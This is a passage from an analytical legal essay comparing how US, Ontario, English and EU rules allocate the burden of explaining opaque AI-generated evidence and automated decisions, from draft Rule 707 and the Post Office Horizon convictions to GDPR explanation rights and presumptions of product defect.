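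The committee's list of considerations narrows the exception. A judge should ask whether the training data represent the population in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in sufficiently similar circumstances, and whether evaluators independent of the developer have examined it. The judge should also ask whether someone can reproduce or audit the output, and whether the opponent has received enough information about how and why the process works. The British tests on sharp photographs would not support a match from a dark, blurred picture, but a test on comparable pictures might, even if nobody could explain the match. The draft is thus closer to the view that testing can replace explanation than its opening presumption suggests, but the proponent bears the loss if nobody has done the right test.

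Some of the committee's wording would cause problems. It gives no figure for a "low" error rate, and even a low rate can leave most matches wrong when the database is large. The committee also asks for evidence of both training and a low error rate, so a police force whose supplier keeps the training data secret might fail even with an excellent independent test. That would be harsh, but there is good reason to ask about the training data, because a test that reuses training photographs makes the network look more accurate than it is.

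The committee also writes that a process becomes inexplicable "because the machine has developed the ability to program itself". That is the wrong reason, and a party whose network has frozen weights could argue that the whole passage does not apply to its system. The committee could avoid this problem by referring to systems whose outputs nobody can explain.

The two exceptions also differ on whether an expert is needed. The rule itself lets a judge do without one in exceptional circumstances, while the passage on inexplicable processes assumes that an expert will describe the training. Whether a party can satisfy the rule by offering an opaque network's output with only a published study depends on which passage the judge follows.

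A proponent who needs an expert to get the output admitted would not have to call her before the jury. Roth pointed out at the meeting that the word "provide" might let the proponent submit the expert's conclusions in an affidavit. Lawyers for Civil Justice, a group that represents corporate defendants, asks in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee on Evidence* whether the other side could then test the evidence properly at trial. The committee recognizes the problem and suggests that the opponent could use reports, inconsistent earlier outputs or their own expert, and that the judge could warn the jury that machines make mistakes. So once the judge admits the output, much of the practical burden moves to the opponent. The version that required an expert at trial would have kept that burden on the proponent, but it would have cost more.

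### Why the project stalled

On May 7, 2026, the committee decided to consult technical experts and litigators before publishing the redraft for further comment. The Standing Committee, which supervises the committee, took no action on the rule in June. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that the experts struggled to separate "AI-generated" evidence from ordinary uses of software when they met the committee in Boston on October 15.

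The redraft's definition made that difficulty predictable, because it covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. The bank's fraud network fits that definition, but so does COMPAS. The trading program in *Quoine* perhaps fits it too, even though Boonen could explain every rule in the program. Roth's wording would avoid the question of what counts as AI, because it depends on whether the software drew a conclusion. Judges would still have to decide what counts as a conclusion, but they already do something similar when they separate expert opinions from ordinary testimony.

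On November 3, Overley (2026) reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. PolicyRisk's *Appellate Rules Committee Sets October Hybrid Meeting Date* lists the Standing Committee's next meeting for January 5, 2027. Furman told his colleagues that the companion rule on deepfakes could not take effect before December 2028 if they published it in summer 2026. On the same timetable, if the project were revived and Rule 707 published in summer 2027, the rule would take effect in December 2029 at the earliest.

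According to Solum, Bellin would instead close the gap with the hearsay rule. If a judge treated ChatGPT's conclusion as hearsay, the police officer could not repeat it unless an exception applied. Furman's committee thinks the hearsay rule probably does not apply to AI, because the rule's remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program. That objection seems weak, since courts normally exclude hearsay because the other side cannot cross-examine the speaker. The real difficulty is that judges would need an exception for well-tested systems, and would then again have to decide how much testing is enough.

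### Ontario's proposed rules

Ontario is considering a more flexible rule for civil cases. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) describes draft rules from a committee chaired by Peter Lauwers, an appeal judge. When a party acknowledges that an AI system produced its evidence, the judge could require the party to identify the system, the training data, the inputs and prompts, and evidence of validity and reliability. The committee is particularly concerned about unrepresentative samples and about discrimination that Ontario's human rights code prohibits.

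Prompts are a special case because they may reveal a lawyer's strategy. Lauwers gives the example of asking a system to compare a worker's productivity, or her *lack* of productivity, with that of her peers. The two prompts would produce materially different results. A party could withhold its prompts, but the judge might then refuse the evidence. Under such a rule, Charles Ranson's failure to remember what he had typed into Copilot would have been a problem for the party that called him, and the judge would not have needed to guess what he had asked.

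The draft is stricter about undisclosed AI, making AI-generated material presumptively inadmissible if the court finds that a party offered it without disclosing it. Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026) reports that the 2025 consultation version required the party offering challenged material to show that its probative value probably exceeded its prejudicial effect. The presumption is sensible for a fabricated recording, but depending on the final wording, it might also apply to a photograph that a phone had sharpened automatically.

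The Toronto Lawyers' Association argued that existing law already covers AI evidence, much as the Department of Justice did in the United States. Lauwers calls the version his committee sent to the attorney general "seriously amended". The text was still not public in mid-November 2026, so it is too early to know how strict the rules will be. Their main weakness is probably that a party cannot tell in advance how much explanation a particular judge will require, and may have to prepare for the most demanding judge.

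### The English presumption and the Post Office

English courts, by contrast, presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. Someone who disputes a computer record therefore has the burden of production. Once they offer real evidence of a fault, the party relying on the record has to prove that the computer was working.

The law used to be stricter in criminal cases. From 1984, a statute required the prosecution to show that a computer had been operating properly. The Law Commission, which advises on reform, recommended repeal in 1997, partly because it thought most computer errors were either obvious or caused by someone entering the wrong data. Parliament repealed the requirement in 1999, and the presumption began to apply in 2000.

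Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system for its branches, was conventional software, not a neural network. It sometimes showed shortfalls that did not exist, and between 1999 and 2015 prosecutors obtained more than 900 convictions of people who ran branches, for offences such as theft and false accounting. Seema Misra, one of those convicted, went to prison in 2010 while pregnant. Her expert had suspected problems with Horizon but lacked the records he needed to prove them. In 2019, after several hundred branch managers had sued, a High Court judge found that bugs in the system could cause false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament quashed most of the rest by statute in 2024.

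The presumption was only partly to blame. Many defendants pleaded guilty, and the Court of Appeal found that the Post Office had failed to investigate and to disclose known problems. But the presumption made those failures far more damaging, because the defendants could rebut it only with evidence of faults, and the Post Office and its supplier held that evidence.

A good overall record would not have protected honest managers. Suppose a system covers 10,000 branches, and in one year 20 managers steal. The system detects all 20 thefts but also reports a large false shortfall at ten honest branches. It is right about 99.9% of branches, but investigators visit only the 30 with reported shortfalls, and a third of the people they accuse are innocent. A presumption based on how computers usually behave is least reliable in cases brought because the computer reported something unusual.

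The presumption is harder to apply to a neural network. When ResNet-50 labeled a squirrel a sea lion, the computer was working properly in the sense that it carried out every multiplication correctly. If the presumption covers only the arithmetic, the prosecution would still have to prove that the network's answers tend to be right. If judges extend it to the answers, the accused would have to find a fault in billions of weights. The Law Commission's reasoning does not support the broader reading, because a network's mistakes are often neither obvious nor caused by bad data entry.

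Between January and April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on reform. It proposed to concentrate on software-generated evidence and leave aside routine material such as text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings. It would face the same problem of definition as the American committee. By the end of 2025 the government had not changed the law.

### Explanations owed to the person affected

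The rules described so far concern evidence that a party brings to court. European Union law also gives people a right to an explanation outside court, which they may need to decide whether to sue.

The leading case is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the EU's highest court decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk using an automated assessment. She asked how the agency had reached that rating. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people subject to certain automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

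The court held that the agency must explain, in a form she can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to obtain the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, so an arithmetic trace would fail. A counterfactual explanation may be sufficient. The duty does not depend on whether the software is a neural network, so a company cannot avoid it by choosing opaque software.

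The agency also claimed that its method was a trade secret. The court held that the agency must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the agency's interest against the customer's. It also rejected an Austrian law that generally denied access whenever a business secret was at risk.

General test results would not satisfy this duty, because an error rate does not tell the customer how the agency used her data. But she gains less than a party does when the judge excludes the other side's evidence. If the agency cannot explain the score, it breaks the law and may have to pay a fine or compensation, but the refusal does not automatically lapse. The explanation can also be truthful but selective, like a letter from the bank that mentions only the size of the transfer.

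Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to ask an organization for a clear explanation of a decision based on the output of a *high-risk* system, even if the decision was not fully automated. High-risk systems include many of those used for hiring and credit scoring. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A person has this right if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, and only where other EU law does not already provide it.

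An employer might satisfy Article 86 by explaining that a recruiter read the applications after a network ranked them, and that this applicant lacked the required experience. The employer would not have to explain how the network produced its ranking. In that respect, the article is closer to Górski's duty to justify the decision than to a duty to explain the model. The customer whose transfer the bank blocked probably could not use Article 86, because the Act's list of high-risk financial systems excludes those that detect fraud.

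Under the original timetable, Article 86 applied from August 2, 2026. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the main duties for the systems concerned to December 2, 2027. The postponement does not seem to cover Article 86, but the article applies only if a system counts as high-risk, so companies may argue that nobody can use it until the rest of the regime takes effect.

### Presumptions against the manufacturer

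The EU's revised Product Liability Directive shifts the burden further than any of these rules, but only for certain kinds of harm. It covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and treats software, including AI, as a product. People can claim for death, injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data, but not for a refused loan, an unfair hiring decision or a blocked transfer. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive to help claimants prove fault in other AI cases, but withdrew it in 2025.

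The claimant still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link. Suppose a driverless car hits a cyclist and nobody can explain why its network failed to identify him. The directive would help him in stages:

1. If he presents enough facts to make his claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets, and to present it in an understandable form.
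2. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes that the car was defective. It also does so after an obvious malfunction in ordinary use, or if the car broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm.
3. If he has the evidence but technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, he needs to show only that a defect, a causal link or both are likely. The court then presumes what he could not prove.

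The manufacturer can rebut each presumption. According to the directive's preamble, the cyclist can establish that he faces excessive difficulty without explaining how the AI system works or why its features make causation hard to prove. So the network's opacity helps him, though it would usually be a disadvantage in an ordinary claim.

It is less clear how much the third stage lowers the standard. "Likely" may be hardly any easier to meet where claimants must normally show only that something is more likely than not, but the change could be large in countries whose courts demand near certainty. National courts, and eventually the EU's highest court, will have to settle what "likely" means.

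### The rules compared

| Rule | Who must explain | What counts as an explanation | Whether testing can replace it | Who loses if neither is available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal law now, output offered without an expert | Nobody, clearly | Unsettled | Unsettled | Often the opponent |
| Rule 707, May 2026 draft (not in force) | The proponent, ordinarily through an expert | How the system reliably produced the evidence | Yes, given a low error rate and, as a rule, an expert on the training | The proponent |
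| Ontario proposal (not in force) | The proponent, if the judge asks | The system, its training data and inputs, and perhaps the prompts | Partly, since tests can show validity and reliability | Probably the proponent |
| English presumption | Nobody, until the opponent has evidence of a fault | Proof that the computer was working properly | Probably | The opponent |
| GDPR, after *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | The company that decides or scores automatically | How it used this person's data to get this result | No, though rerunning the system on changed data may supply the explanation | The company breaks the law, but its decision may stand |
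| AI Act, Article 86 | The organization that uses the system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | No | As under the GDPR |
| Product Liability Directive | The claimant must prove a defect, but the manufacturer must disclose evidence | Relevant evidence, in an understandable form | The manufacturer can use tests to rebut a presumption | The manufacturer if a defect is likely, otherwise the claimant |

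### Who pays for the explanation

A rule that requires the proponent to provide an expert can keep a poor litigant from using her own evidence. Critics quoted by National Law Review warned that Rule 707 would produce an "uneven playing field" for this reason. Suppose a worker claims $20,000 in unpaid wages and uses an AI tool to reconstruct her hours from two years of phone records. If an expert costs $15,000, she will probably have to do without the tool, while her employer could easily afford an expert.

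But suppose the employer offers its own AI reconstruction through a manager who knows nothing about the software. Without a rule like 707, the worker has to pay the $15,000 to challenge it. Whether such a rule helps poorer people depends on how often they offer AI evidence and how often they face it. In criminal cases the state has far more access to these tools than defendants do, so the rule should help more defendants than it hurts. Law360 reports that litigators in both civil and criminal cases have warned that judges already accept AI evidence at face value, which hurts parties without an expert the most.

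Rule 707 would still burden defendants somewhat. It applies to both sides, so the accused would need to meet it to introduce an analysis that might clear him. He may also learn only during the trial that he needs one. Roth therefore asked for a good-cause exception to the notice requirement. The committee could add this exception with little downside, but lowering the standard for the defense alone would help the accused more.

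Published tests could make the rule much cheaper to satisfy. One independent study of how a face recognition system performs on poor images could serve hundreds of cases, as the British laboratory's reports could for sharp images. But under the May draft, a party would need an expert to rely on such a study, except in exceptional circumstances. Judges could save poorer litigants a lot of money by accepting a recent, independent test on comparable cases as an ordinary way to establish reliability, provided the other side gets the data and can run a few tests of its own.

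Developers would bear part of the burden too. National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026) predicts that hearings under Rule 707 will require disclosure of error rates, training data and validation studies, which companies that have spent years on a tool are reluctant to reveal. A company could refuse, but its customers might then be unable to use the tool's outputs in court. The procedure in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, where an authority or a court reviews the secret material before deciding what the other side may see, would protect most of the information these companies have reason to fear losing. It works less well if the judge needs help understanding the material, and a small company may find even a private hearing expensive if every case requires one.

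Where the burden of proof falls also affects developers' incentives. A manufacturer that faces a presumption of defect if it withholds evidence has a reason to keep its logs, save the version of the network that made each decision and test it on difficult cases. Under the English presumption that computers work properly, a company that investigates complaints about its software risks creating the only evidence that could be used against it.
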